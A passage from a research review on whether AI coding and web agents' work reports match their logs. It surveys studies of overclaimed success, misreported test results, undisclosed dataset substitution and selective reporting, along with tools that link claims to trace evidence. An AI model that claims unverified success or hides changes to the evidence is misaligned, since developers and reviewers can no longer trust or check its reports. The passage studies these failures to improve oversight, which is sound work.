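Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ |P|

A divergence score of 0 means every planned type of step appears in the log in the planned order. The mean was 0.357 in the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan and log, and agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average. Divergence didn't predict whether a developer later corrected the code (odds ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.74 to 1.35). Leaving the plan was common, and probably often sensible once the agent had read the code. The shop agent would score 0 even though it never ran the full test suite.

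The second measure, which the researchers call repair, compares the report with both other lists:

Repair = LCS(R, P) ÷ |R| − LCS(R, L) ÷ |R|

The score is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log. For the shop agent it is 3/4 − 4/4 = −0.25, so that report fits the log better. Across 2,327 sessions, the median was exactly zero, the mean was 0.105, and 38.7% of sessions scored above zero. Reports didn't generally fit the plan better than the log.

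Repair scores rose as agents diverged further from their plans. The regression slope was 0.771, so the predicted repair score is 0.771 higher for an agent that followed none of its plan than for one that followed all of it. In the sessions where agents diverged most, their reports resembled the abandoned plan more than the log.

Some of this slope comes from the definitions. If the whole plan appears in the log in order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so repair can't be positive. In general:

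Repair ≤ Divergence × |P| ÷ |R|

With six planned steps and four claims, the medians in the study, repair can't exceed 0.5 when divergence is one third. Only sessions with higher divergence can have high repair scores, which could produce an upward slope even if agents ignored their plans when writing reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the three lists and kept 95% of the slope, but that doesn't remove the ceiling. They could test for its effect by pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session and measuring how much of the slope remains. Without such a test, the slope is only weak evidence that agents describe abandoned plans as if they had carried them out. The researchers make no claim about intent or about whether the reports are wrong about outcomes.

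### Giving a reader the summary or the trace

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested what a coding agent can do with each kind of record. The agent had to improve a scaffold for another model that classified texts, for example by predicting a criminal charge from a description of a case. It wrote a new version, got feedback on its performance, and tried again. In every condition, the agent could see the code and scores of earlier versions. In one condition it also received summaries written by a language model, and in another it could search the full traces.

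| Feedback besides the code | Median accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Scores and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

Adding summaries made almost no difference to the median version, and the best version was slightly worse. With the traces, even the median version beat the best version from the other two conditions. Lee and colleagues suggest that the summaries removed details the agent needed for diagnosis. *MoMHa* (2026) reports the same comparison, with best accuracies of 41.0% without summaries, 34.9% with summaries and 57.0% with traces. It offers a more specific explanation, that when a system calls a model several times, a summary can hide which call failed. Its figures are so close to those in *Meta-Harness* that they shouldn't count as an independent replication.

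The gap is large, but it comes from one kind of task and one coding agent, Claude Code. The agent was looking for the cause of a failure, which probably needs more detail than confirming that a file changed. It could also search the traces with ordinary command-line tools instead of reading them from start to finish, while a person reviewing a pull request may not have the time or patience to go through them.

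Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gave a language model papers written by two automated research systems and asked whether the research had particular flaws, such as training on the test data. Half of the projects in each set had the flaw. With the paper alone, the model was right 51.4% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time. It found 78.3% of the flaws instead of 47.0%, though it still wrongly flagged 30.0% of the sound projects. The researchers had planted some of the flaws themselves and edited the logs to match, so naturally occurring flaws may be harder to find. They also added the logs and code together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

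In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) hid parts of a trace from models that had already judged the run correctly. When the researchers grouped several operations under one higher-level action, the models lost 31.0% of their correct verdicts, either changing to a wrong verdict or giving none. The loss was 30.9% when the trace showed a second agent's returned result but not its work, and 20.3% when a marker replaced earlier history. None of these conditions used an ordinary written summary, but the first two resemble a work report that gives the result of a step without the details.

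The researchers then restored different amounts of evidence in a smaller test with two models and two sets of tasks. Restoring the exact records recovered 73.6% to 82.5% of the lost verdicts. Restoring only the names of the actions and tools, in order but without their inputs or outputs, recovered 34.0% to 53.9%. So a work report that listed every action, with an omission score of zero, could still leave out much of what a checker needs. Asking the models again with nothing restored recovered 22.5% to 33.1%, so some of the original loss came from the models' inconsistency.

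### Which omissions matter to an inspector

Every summary has to leave something out, so a high omission score isn't a fault in itself. The score also doesn't include checks the agent never made, because they have no log entries to omit. An inspector can notice a missing check only by comparing the log with something that shows what should be there, such as the plan, the user's instructions or a standard procedure.

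Skipped checks are especially hard to find from a final message. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk where an agent must confirm that a customer is eligible before issuing a refund. He then introduced single faults into correct runs, including a refund without the eligibility check. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A small language model that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When Mohammadi gave the same model the full trace and told it to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

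The model couldn't have found the faults from the reply alone, because the texts it had to tell apart were identical. It could find them once it had the steps, but part of the improvement came from the instruction to check each step. When the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, it did worse. The faults were also simple and artificial. Reading the trace didn't make the model check the reply properly, either. Mohammadi had added one of four invented promises to some replies. While checking each step, the model always flagged one of these promises but caught the other three in only one of 42 cases.

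Failed attempts matter when an agent reports only its best result. Suppose a useless method has a 5% chance of looking good in any one experiment. If an agent runs 20 independent experiments, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A report that describes only the best experiment may be accurate about it, but a reader needs to know about the other 19 to judge the result.

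Luo and colleagues found a selection problem of this kind in both research systems. They gave each system five candidate experiments and, in one condition, reversed the test results so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results did best on the test. One system, The AI Scientist v2, chose that candidate in 49% of trials, compared with none when the test results agreed with the training and validation results. A reader couldn't tell from a paper about the winning candidate how the system had picked it. The model auditor found 32% of these problems from the papers alone and 67% with the logs and code.

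A summary can safely leave out other failed attempts, such as the shop agent's first test run. The agent fixed the code rather than just rerunning the test until it passed, so a reader can judge the later result without knowing about the first.

Changes to the evidence itself can matter even more. In one run that Luo and colleagues examined, the other system, Agent Laboratory, used only part of the test data it had received and scored 71%, slightly above its 70% reference. In another run, it made up a dataset, with a note in the log that this would allow faster training or prototyping. Neither run's paper disclosed the change, so a reader would mistake the reported accuracy for a result on the assigned data.

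An abandoned step usually matters less, since divergence from the plan didn't predict later corrections, but it does matter when somebody was relying on that step. If the shop's owner had approved the plan because it included the full test suite, she would need to know that the agent hadn't run it. If the agent had planned to edit one file but found the fault in another, it wouldn't need to report every detail of the change of plan.

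### Summaries on condition that the records are available

US federal courts also deal with records too large to go through conveniently. Rule 1006, *Summaries to Prove Content*, in the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, lets a court admit a summary, chart or calculation as evidence of what such records contain. The records must themselves be admissible, but nobody has to introduce them at trial. The side offering the summary must make the originals or duplicates available for the other parties to examine or copy "at a reasonable time and place", and the court can order that side to produce them. This wording dates from 1 December 2024, and Crushendo's study aid *FRE 1006 Summaries* lists it as current through 5 November 2026.

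The rule helps answer the objection about omission. It allows a summary to be shorter than the records, with access to the records as a safeguard. An agent's work report could meet a similar condition if the developer keeps the trace, the files and the test output, and a reviewer can open them before deciding whether to accept the work. A report wouldn't meet it if the trace disappeared with the agent's temporary environment. The shop agent's report wouldn't need this kind of exception, since anyone can conveniently read its eleven-line trace.

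The comparison with court is limited because the opposing party there has a reason to look for errors and usually a lawyer to do it, whereas a developer who wants the feature finished may have neither the motive nor the time. Access to the log is also less useful if the reviewer has to search hundreds of entries for the one that supports a sentence. An agent's report could cite the log entry for each claim, much as a company handing over boxes of invoices can label them by month.

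## When real work does not support the reported conclusion

A link from a sentence to a log entry helps only if the entry supports the sentence. Line 7 of the shop agent's trace, for example, doesn't support "All tests pass". In most of the mistaken claims that researchers have examined closely, the agent likewise did edit the file or run the test, but then reported a result that this work hadn't established.

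### Claims that agents took back

To find agents' mistaken claims, Yang and colleagues started with 1,221 episodes in which a developer had objected to an agent's account of its own work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had labelled these episodes in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. Yang and colleagues traced each complaint back to the agent's original report and kept a claim only if the agent had then admitted or corrected the mistake. That left 395 claims, of which they could classify 339.

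A claim could fail because the records contradicted it or because it went beyond what they supported, in which case it might still be true. Two of the researchers independently sorted the 339 claims into eleven types, which form four categories. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), averaged 0.757 across the types.

| Category | Claims | Share | Types, with the number of claims in each |
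|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | Part of the required work was missing (110); the change failed under a condition it was meant to handle (71); the agent took an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked (56) |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | Wrong result of a check (21), wrong account of an action (13), wrong quantity (11) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | Unproven cause (25), wrong rule about how a tool or program behaves (17) |
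| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | Evidence from the wrong object (13), the wrong version (12) or the wrong source (3) |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a claim can have several labels.

Only 13 of the 339 claims misdescribed an action, and even some of those had real work behind them. One agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had only imported the code. Overstated success was far more common. For example, an agent raised a service's default search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. The agent did make the edit, but the user interface still requested 100 results at a time, so the new default never applied.

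The faulty explanations often began as reasonable guesses. In one case, an audio program played no sound, and a second agent suggested that one component might not be receiving any audio. The main agent reported as fact that this component produced a silent stream, though nobody had tested it separately. Later checks didn't settle the question.

These shares are based only on claims where a developer noticed the problem and objected, the agent conceded, and the log contained enough to reconstruct the dispute. Developers will notice a feature that still doesn't work as soon as they try it, but they may never discover that an explanation was wrong. Overstated success could therefore be over-represented, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the way they selected cases may have changed the proportions.

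### Four reports with real evidence behind them

One agent was working on a contributor's pull request that conflicted with the main code. It merged the two sets of changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, pushed the result and reported "Done." But the pull request took its code from the contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository, and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository. The tests were good evidence about the merged code, but they did not show whether that code had reached the pull request. The agent checked which commit the pull request pointed to only after the user noticed that the conflicts were still there, and it made another failed push before finding the fork.

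The agent that pushed a fix to a live service reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy status message it relied on named an older commit. The agent should have compared that commit with the one it had just pushed. It already had both, so it didn't need to run another command.

The agent that filtered the output of Biome, the code checker, reported "All clean" based on the one line that the filter had kept. That line ended "No fixes applied", which is easy to misread as "nothing needed fixing". The agent should have read Biome's full output. Other checks in the same session did succeed, which probably made the conclusion look safer than it was.

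After the rebuilt OpenCode plugin passed its start-up test with a mock client, the agent told the user that it "should start normally" and wouldn't hang. The agent had not started OpenCode itself with the plugin installed, and when the user did, it hung. This is the most debatable of the four cases, since "should" expresses some doubt and the agent asked the user to try again. Yang and colleagues count it because the agent ended its report by assuring the user that the plugin would start. They suggest reporting the test and its mock client, then saying that start-up in OpenCode still needs to be checked.

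Evidence links would have helped with some of these reports more than others. A link from "deployed and healthy" to the status message would have shown the reader the wrong commit. A link from "All clean" to the filtered line might have made the claim more convincing to readers who didn't know how Biome words its output. For the plugin and the pull request, the agent hadn't yet obtained the necessary evidence, so there was nothing to link to.

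### Sound evidence about the wrong thing

The healthy status is misattributed evidence, a true result about a different version or object from the one in the claim. Another agent pushed a fix to a release process and told the user that it was "already on that PR". The pull request had been merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix, so the fix was on the branch but not in the merged code, which shared the branch's name.

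An agent can also change the wrong object because it looks like the right one. A user wanted an error message to appear inside a card on one screen of an application. The agent instead edited a list on the Settings page, which had similar code, and reported that the message would now appear in the card. The diff would have shown the kind of change the report described, so a reader would have had to trace which screen used that code to find the mistake.

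These mistakes make up a small part of the collection, but they are probably harder than most for a developer to notice. They can also be serious, because someone may rely on a security fix that isn't in the running program. A checker can catch them only if the record identifies what the agent tested or changed, for example by commit, file and server. A result such as "7 passed" or "healthy" isn't enough on its own.

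### How many reports contain an unsupported claim

Yang and colleagues couldn't tell from the admitted mistakes how common such claims are, so they drew a separate sample that didn't depend on anyone complaining. They picked 500 SWE-chat sessions at random, left out those related to their earlier work, and took one report from each session that had one. After removing texts that weren't work reports or that they couldn't classify, they had 435 reports. One researcher compared every report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. In 162 reports (37.24%), they found at least one claim that the records contradict or don't establish, which they call an unfaithful claim.

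Of those 162 reports, 100 contained more than one. Yang and colleagues also tested an automated checker, FaithDetector, on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports. Its published error rates imply that about a fifth of those claims were unfaithful. The reports averaged nearly six claims each, so if the unfaithful claims had been scattered at random, most reports would probably have contained at least one. But 63% of the reports contained none, and 57 contained three or more. An inspector who finds one unsupported claim in a report therefore has good reason to check the report's other claims.

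Yang and colleagues say that 37.24% is not an estimate for all of SWE-chat. They took one report per session, so a report from a session with ten reports was a tenth as likely to be selected as the only report in a session. The figure is too low if long sessions produce worse reports, and too high if they produce better ones. The researchers also kept reports in the total when they couldn't settle some of the claims, which can only lower the figure. Chance could move it by about 4.5 percentage points either way. SWE-chat's own limits, such as its early adopters and missing sessions, also apply here.

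Sorting out an admitted mistake took a median of three further messages from the user and 19 tool calls. The averages were higher, at 4.3 messages and 35 tool calls, because a few cases needed many more. The agents spent a median of 5.6 minutes responding and running commands, and an average of 12.7. These times exclude the gap between an agent's answer and the user's next message, when the user may have been reading or testing, so they are a poor measure of human effort.

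Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages about these problems, compared with 17.9% of messages from other sessions. Some of that difference may be annoyance that the software still didn't work, regardless of what the report had said. The researchers chose the comparison sessions at random and didn't match them for whether the software was failing.

### What developers object to

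Tang and colleagues studied a much larger set of sessions, 20,574 from 1,639 repositories. About 5,800 came from SWE-chat and the rest from SpecStory, a tool that saves conversations with coding agents. A language model searched each session for places where a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. A second pass discarded almost half of the episodes found in the first, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

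The agent misreported the state of its own work in 22.58% of the episodes. Typically, it announced that an upload, test or deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. In 27.56% of these cases, the agent also broke an explicit instruction, for example by claiming to have met a condition the developer had set when it hadn't.

The 22.58% is a percentage of complaints, so it doesn't measure how many reports are false. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes, which would affect fewer than 18% of sessions even if each came from a different session. But the data leave out cases where a developer never noticed a false report, or noticed it and fixed the code without complaining.

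Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. This is weak evidence that agents' reports got worse. Developers pushed back less often per message over the same period, so misreporting could have become rarer even as its share grew. Misreporting is also more common in command-line sessions (26.7% of episodes) than in sessions inside a code editor (20.4%), and command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months. Within each kind of session, the share still rose, but too little to rule out chance.

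Yang and colleagues started from these same labels, so this doesn't independently confirm their work. But it includes thousands of sessions from outside SWE-chat, and developers in those sessions complained about the same thing.

### Tasks with a known outcome

In a benchmark, a program can check whether the agent succeeded, so detecting a failure doesn't depend on a user complaint. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used such checks to study "false success", in which an agent claims to have completed a task that the program marks as failed. Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that it had issued a refund when the database contained none.

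Models from eight families made 9,876 attempts and failed 1,730 of them. Advani classified the closing messages of the failed attempts by searching for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I cannot". By this measure, 616 (35.6%) contained a claim of success, 753 contained an admission of failure and 361 were ambiguous. People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them. The rate of false success claims ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that an action must have worked instead of checking.

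The kind of task also seemed to matter. Agents claimed success in nearly half of their failures on airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of their failures on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the result. Agents may report more honestly when somebody else can see the outcome, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because telecom was the only setting with such a check and contained just 15 false successes.

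The highest figure comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps for email, shopping and payments. The agents recorded either "success" or "fail" in a database, so Advani didn't have to interpret prose. Among failed attempts with such a record, agents had recorded "success" in 75.8%. Advani left out 3,120 attempts in which the agent recorded nothing. The models were also old, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents.

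Advani's tau2-bench counts can replace the invented ones in the earlier calculation of how often an agent's claim of success is true. The agents succeeded in 82.5% of all attempts. If they reported every success, they made 8,146 true claims and 616 false ones, so a claim of success was right 93% of the time. Counting the ambiguous messages as claims lowers this to 89%. An agent can therefore claim success after a third of its failures and still be right about nine times in ten, because most of its attempts succeed.

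Agents fail far more often on the tasks in *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which asks coding agents to build or improve other agents. The builder gets a written requirement and a few example cases, and the researchers then test the delivered agent on hidden cases. When the builders had to create an agent from scratch, the results averaged 11.2 out of 100, and 20 of 50 scored zero.

Even so, the builder's own records contradicted only six of the 42 reports on creating an agent and three of the 19 on improving one, or about 15% overall. This is possible because a builder's records can look much better than its product. In 11 of the creation runs, the agent scored at least 90 on the example cases by the end of development, but these agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. A builder that reported success on the examples would have had records to support that claim.

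The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion and none of which admitted partial failure. This is partly because the researchers were counting false claims of completion, which a report that admits unfinished work is unlikely to contain. Still, a reviewer with limited time could first check the records behind reports that admit no problems.

The agents that the builders delivered also made false reports. In 13 of the 33 runs in which a builder added features to an existing agent, the resulting agent reported outcomes that its own logs or stored data contradicted. One agent meant to write documentation left four of its five required kinds of output empty in every hidden case, yet declared each run complete.

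### Finding out what the agent knew

Because a task can fail for reasons the agent couldn't have discovered, some experiments test whether the agent's report matches what it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with agents that were required to review a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review even though its session showed otherwise, or didn't mention the gap. Agents that overclaimed were also more likely than agents that opened every file to miss defects the researchers had planted.

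Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, found much less misreporting in small coding tasks. Each task had a correct solution, a shortcut that looked finished and a hidden check. Fourteen combinations of model and scaffold did six tasks three times each. Most never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. Codex and Gemini CLI, the worst, each did so in two of 12 runs.

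Parikh also compared each final message with the agent's command log. A run counted against an agent that claimed tests passed without running any, didn't mention a destructive command it had run, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the other agents never did.

These numbers are too small to show that any agent is reliable. An agent that misreports a fifth of its runs would still have about a 7% chance of reporting 12 in a row correctly. The tasks were also short, with one line of instructions and a small repository. A long review gives an agent many more chances to skip something and not mention it.

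The agents differed much more in a test where the user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Parikh counted how often each agent went along without mentioning the contradiction. Claude Code never did so in six replies, and Codex did so every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in three of six replies inside Gemini CLI but in all six inside another scaffold, OpenCode. A rate measured for a model may therefore not hold for the same model in a different product.

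### Pull requests that match their code

Two studies of agent-written pull requests found a much better match between what agents wrote and what they did. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 of them and found a serious mismatch between description and code in only 406, or 1.7%. They gave each pull request a score between 0 and 1:

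Score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The first part measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The second measures whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, were changed. The third measures whether its wording suits the kind of task. A score below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch.

None of this involves checking individual claims. On 600 pull requests that two of the researchers read and labelled, the score found 54.8% of the serious mismatches, and 74.2% of those it flagged were real. If those rates held for the whole collection, the true figure would be about 2.4% rather than 1.7%. They may not hold, because the researchers chose the 600 to cover the whole range of scores. The 1.7% also counts partial mismatches as matches.

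The researchers then classified 432 pull requests with a partial or serious mismatch by hand. The most common problem (45.4%) was a description of changes that weren't in the code. Some of these may be pull requests an agent opened but never finished, since the researchers advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". GitHub Copilot accounted for 234 of the 406 serious mismatches, and developers accepted only 3.4% of those.

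*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 pull requests written by agents with 5,081 written by people. It used CodeBERT, a model that converts text and code into lists of numbers, to measure how similar each pull request's description was to its diff. The average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people, out of a maximum of 1. Agents also scored slightly higher when a second model was used.

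The human comparison is valuable, and most studies of agents' reports lack one. It suggests that agents describe their edits about as well as people do. But the measure shares a weakness that Rasheed and colleagues found in similarity search, because a wrong description of a change can still score as similar to its diff. The lowest score for any agent-written pull request was 0.72, so a bad match would not stand out much. The study gives no scores for descriptions paired with the wrong diff, which would show how low a bad match can score. It also included only merged pull requests, which excludes many of the worst descriptions, because developers in Gong and colleagues' data accepted 28.3% of pull requests with a serious mismatch, compared with 80.0% of the others.

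Even if both studies are right, they don't conflict with the 37% from SWE-chat, because they compare descriptions only with the diff. The reports on the plugin, the live service and the Biome check could all have described their edits perfectly and still been wrong. Misdescribed actions were also rare among the mistakes that agents admitted, so the two kinds of study agree on that point. Agents seem fairly good at reporting what they changed, but much worse at judging what the change achieved.

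### Why the rates differ so much

The rates in these studies run from 1.7% to 96%, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

| Study | What counts as a problem | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Description scores below a similarity threshold | 23,247 agent-written pull requests | 1.7% |
| Wang, Qian and colleagues | The builder's records contradict its claim of completion | 61 final reports | 15% |
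| Tang and colleagues | Developer objects to the agent's account of its work | 16,118 objections of all kinds | 22.6% |
| Advani, tau2-bench | Agent claims success | 1,730 failed attempts | 35.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one claim that the records contradict or don't establish | 435 work reports | 37.2% |
| *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* | Report claims a complete review or doesn't mention the gap | Runs with an unread file | 59–96% |

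The same agent behaviour can produce rates that differ several-fold, depending on the denominator. False successes in tau2-bench make up 35.6% of failed attempts but 6.2% of all attempts. In SWE-chat, 37% of reports contain an unfaithful claim, but about 20% of individual claims are unfaithful. Counting by report penalises agents that write more, because a longer report has more chances to contain a mistake.

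The definition of a problem matters just as much. Yang and colleagues would count the shop agent's report as unfaithful, because its claim "All tests pass" covers more tests than the agent ran. The *AgentSWE* rule wouldn't count it, since nothing in the trace contradicts the claim. Parikh's rule about tests would also accept it, because the agent did run some. The scoring by Gong and colleagues would probably find no mismatch, as the description mentions a new test and the diff contains one. Tang and colleagues would include the report only if the shop's owner objected. Advani would count it only if `dashboard.py` still puts late orders in the wrong month, because the agent would then have claimed success on a failed task. If the dashboard was right all along, the task succeeded, and the missing test run wouldn't count as a problem.

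## Linking claims to evidence after the work is done

SWE-chat doesn't link the claims in a work report to the tool calls behind them, so Yang and colleagues had to compare their 435 reports with the session records by hand. Some agents can record these links as they work. Otherwise, someone has to reconstruct them from the log, a task several recent systems try to automate.

### Why the order of a log isn't enough

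A log lists steps in the order they happened, which can be a poor guide to how they relate. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentTrails* that a tool call may reuse something produced many steps earlier, while two neighbouring calls may be unrelated. In one physics task, an agent had to find a transition frequency for a hypothetical hydrogen atom. It combined several independent quantities into one constant, used that constant in two energy calculations, and derived the frequency from both results, but the log showed only a sequence of calls.

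AgentTrails first links two calls if a file name, web address or other identifier in the output of one exactly matches an identifier in the input of a later one. In the shop trace, this rule would link line 8, which returned pull request 41, to line 9, which asked for the comments on 41. The rule would miss the link between the failed test on line 5 and the edit on line 6 that fixed the fault, because the test result, "1 failed, 6 passed", shares no identifier with the edit.

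To find links like that one, AgentTrails also collects weaker matches, such as shared values or search terms, and stores them as candidates. A language model then proposes changes to the graph, and the software rejects any that break the order of events or refer to something that doesn't exist. The software keeps exact links, candidates and the model's changes distinct. To test the method, Wu and colleagues marked 234 correct links in 10 logs by hand. They call the first results promising but give no figures.

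*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) notes that even a link based on an exact match shows only that two steps touched the same file or record, not that the later step relied on the earlier one. For example, the shop agent's last edit changed a file that the search on line 1 had found, but the agent made that edit because of the review comment.

### How LEDGER builds its graph

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that links claims to evidence so that a reviewer can work backwards from a conclusion. The system runs alongside a coding agent without changing the agent. The prototype works with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

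LEDGER captures the session through hooks, points at which Codex runs a user-supplied program. It uses them when a session starts, when the user sends a prompt, before and after a tool call, when the agent asks for permission and when it stops. Each time, the program adds a log entry and copies the transcript if Codex provides it. Kim and colleagues treat the copied transcript as the authoritative record because hooks may miss some tool calls. OpenAI's Codex documentation also lists hooks for helper agents and for compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to save space. LEDGER doesn't use these hooks, so it has to rely on the transcript for those events.

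Ordinary code then turns the transcript into *trace records* without using a model. Each record is a message, tool call, result or other session event, with a pointer to its source in the transcript. The code records a gap for any row it doesn't recognise instead of dropping the row. The same transcript should always produce the same trace records.

Next, a second language model, the tracer, groups the trace records into *evidence nodes*, each of which is one piece of work, such as a command with its output. The tracer then groups the evidence nodes into *workflow nodes*, which represent phases of the task, and labels each phase as context, plan, inspect, execute, validate or claim.

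Artifacts such as patches, tables and plots get their own evidence nodes, which a reviewer can open. The tracer finds these artifacts by reading the text of commands and their outputs. If a script changed a second file that isn't named in that text, the graph could lack a node for it.

Finally, the tracer adds edges of six types. The examples here come from the shop task.

| Edge | Meaning | Example |
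|---|---|---|
| frames | A requirement or plan sets the context for something later | The owner's request and the first edit |
| uses | A piece of work takes an object as input | The test run and `export.py` |
| produces | A piece of work creates or changes an object | The last edit and the second version of `export.py` |
| informs | Evidence shapes a later analysis, plan or action | The review comment and the last edit |
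| checked_by | A later step checks a change or result | The first fix and the test run on line 7 |
| supports | Evidence justifies a claim or a choice | "7 passed" and "the export tests passed on the first version" |

Unlike the graph Wang and colleagues define, this one has no edge for evidence that contradicts or invalidates a claim. A failed test can inform a repair, but no edge type marks it as evidence against the agent's conclusion. The definition of checked_by doesn't include the result either, so the edge looks the same whether the check passed or failed. Kim and colleagues leave marking uncertainty and missing support in the graph to future work.

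### One passing status, two test runs

The more revealing of the two LEDGER case studies uses NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks of connected points, or nodes. Kim and colleagues asked Codex, running GPT-5.5, to add a function that finds a shortest path through given nodes in order. To get from A to D by way of B and then C, for example, the function joins the shortest paths from A to B, B to C and C to D without repeating B or C where they meet.

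The agent read the existing shortest-path code, wrote the function and ran tests. After they passed, it checked how the library's other functions handle nodes that aren't in the network. It added a guard for this case and a regression test (a test that would fail if the fault returned), then ran tests again. The final diff shows all this as a single function, and the agent reported one passing run in its closing status.

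The completion claim has supports edges from the changed files, the documentation update, a test run, a check that the function could be imported, and a last review of the diff. A reviewer who wants to know what "passing" covered can go through the changed file. Simplified, and using LEDGER's edge types, the path looks like this:

```
completion claim
  <- supports - changed file
       <- produces - first patch
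                       - checked_by -> test run 1: visits in order,

weighted and unweighted networks
       <- produces - guard patch
                       - checked_by -> test run 2: missing nodes
```

The reviewer can then open each test run to read the command and its output, and each patch to see which lines it changed. The first run tested whether the function visited the nodes in order, both when the connections had different lengths ("weighted") and when they didn't. The regression test covered the guard.

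The reviewer can now ask whether the second run repeated the first run's tests, which Kim and colleagues don't say. If it didn't, the agent never tested the order of visits on the final version, the same gap as in the shop agent's report. The reviewer can follow the graph to the two outputs that would settle this, but one who stopped at the checked_by edge on each patch could wrongly assume that the tests covered the finished function.

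In the other case study, an agent calculated how air pollution varies over the day. The graph links the reported pattern to a plot and tables, and links those to the script that made them. It also includes the script's first run, which failed because an optional package was missing, and the fix. A reviewer can also open the table of missing readings. This matters because treating a missing-value code as a measurement would distort the hourly averages.

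### What LEDGER records and what it infers

The trace records are a reorganised copy of what Codex logged. Everything built on them is the tracer's interpretation, including which records belong together, which phase they form and which edges connect them. Kim and colleagues warn that these choices can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong". They let reviewers inspect the trace records and the logs of the tracer's work, partly so that reviewers can tell the agent's mistakes from the tracer's.

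The tracer infers some links that software could log directly. A scaffold that recorded every file read and write would supply most of the "uses" and "produces" edges without any judgement, and Kim and colleagues want to move towards this kind of logging. A "supports" edge would still need a judgement, so Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate the logged and judged parts of a graph separately. A single accuracy figure for the whole graph could be high because the easy links were right, even if many "supports" edges were wrong.

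Kim and colleagues report no accuracy figure of either kind. Their evidence is the two case studies, which show that the system can produce a useful graph but not how often it does. They didn't test whether reviewers find more mistakes with it, or whether the tracer builds the same graph twice from the same session.

LEDGER keeps the transcript unchanged, so researchers could fairly easily test whether the graph is stable by rebuilding it ten times and counting how many "supports" edges recur. Edges that recur could still be wrong, since a model can repeat a mistake. The agent's own prose, which the tracer reads along with the tool outputs, might cause such mistakes. If the agent writes that a test covers the new function, the tracer might add an edge because of that sentence and not because of the test. Rebuilding the graph with the agent's messages removed would show how much it depends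 on them.

### Reopening the pages behind a web agent's answer

There is better evidence about a system for web agents, which answer questions by searching and clicking through websites. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) measured how well the system picks out evidence and whether it helps people check an answer.

Two researchers first labelled 96 runs by hand, which took about 20 hours. The average run had about 12 steps on five pages, but tracing or verifying the answer required only three of those steps and two of those pages. The other steps were things like loading home pages, scrolling and failed attempts.

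HANSEL gives GPT-5.4 the question, the answer and the log, and asks for the smallest set of pages needed to trace or verify how the agent reached the answer. The model also copies short passages to highlight. HANSEL then opens the live pages and repeats the agent's searches, clicks and filters. In one example, an agent looking for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit had searched Highland Park, a different city. A user could notice the wrong location on the reopened page and correct it there, with the student filter and price sorting still in place.

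The model is told that the evidence doesn't have to show that the answer is correct. HANSEL's links therefore indicate what influenced the answer more than what supports it. They show how the agent seems to have reached its answer, and the user has to judge whether that route justifies it. The model also has to infer the influence, because it reads the log and doesn't rerun the agent.

The model selected 227 pages, with a precision of 0.802 and a recall of 0.863 against the researchers' labels. This means that about 182 of the selected pages matched the labels, about 45 didn't, and the model missed 29 pages of evidence. The researchers judged 446 of its 532 highlighted texts valid. Some of the others weren't visible on the page because the model had mistaken reasoning for page content.

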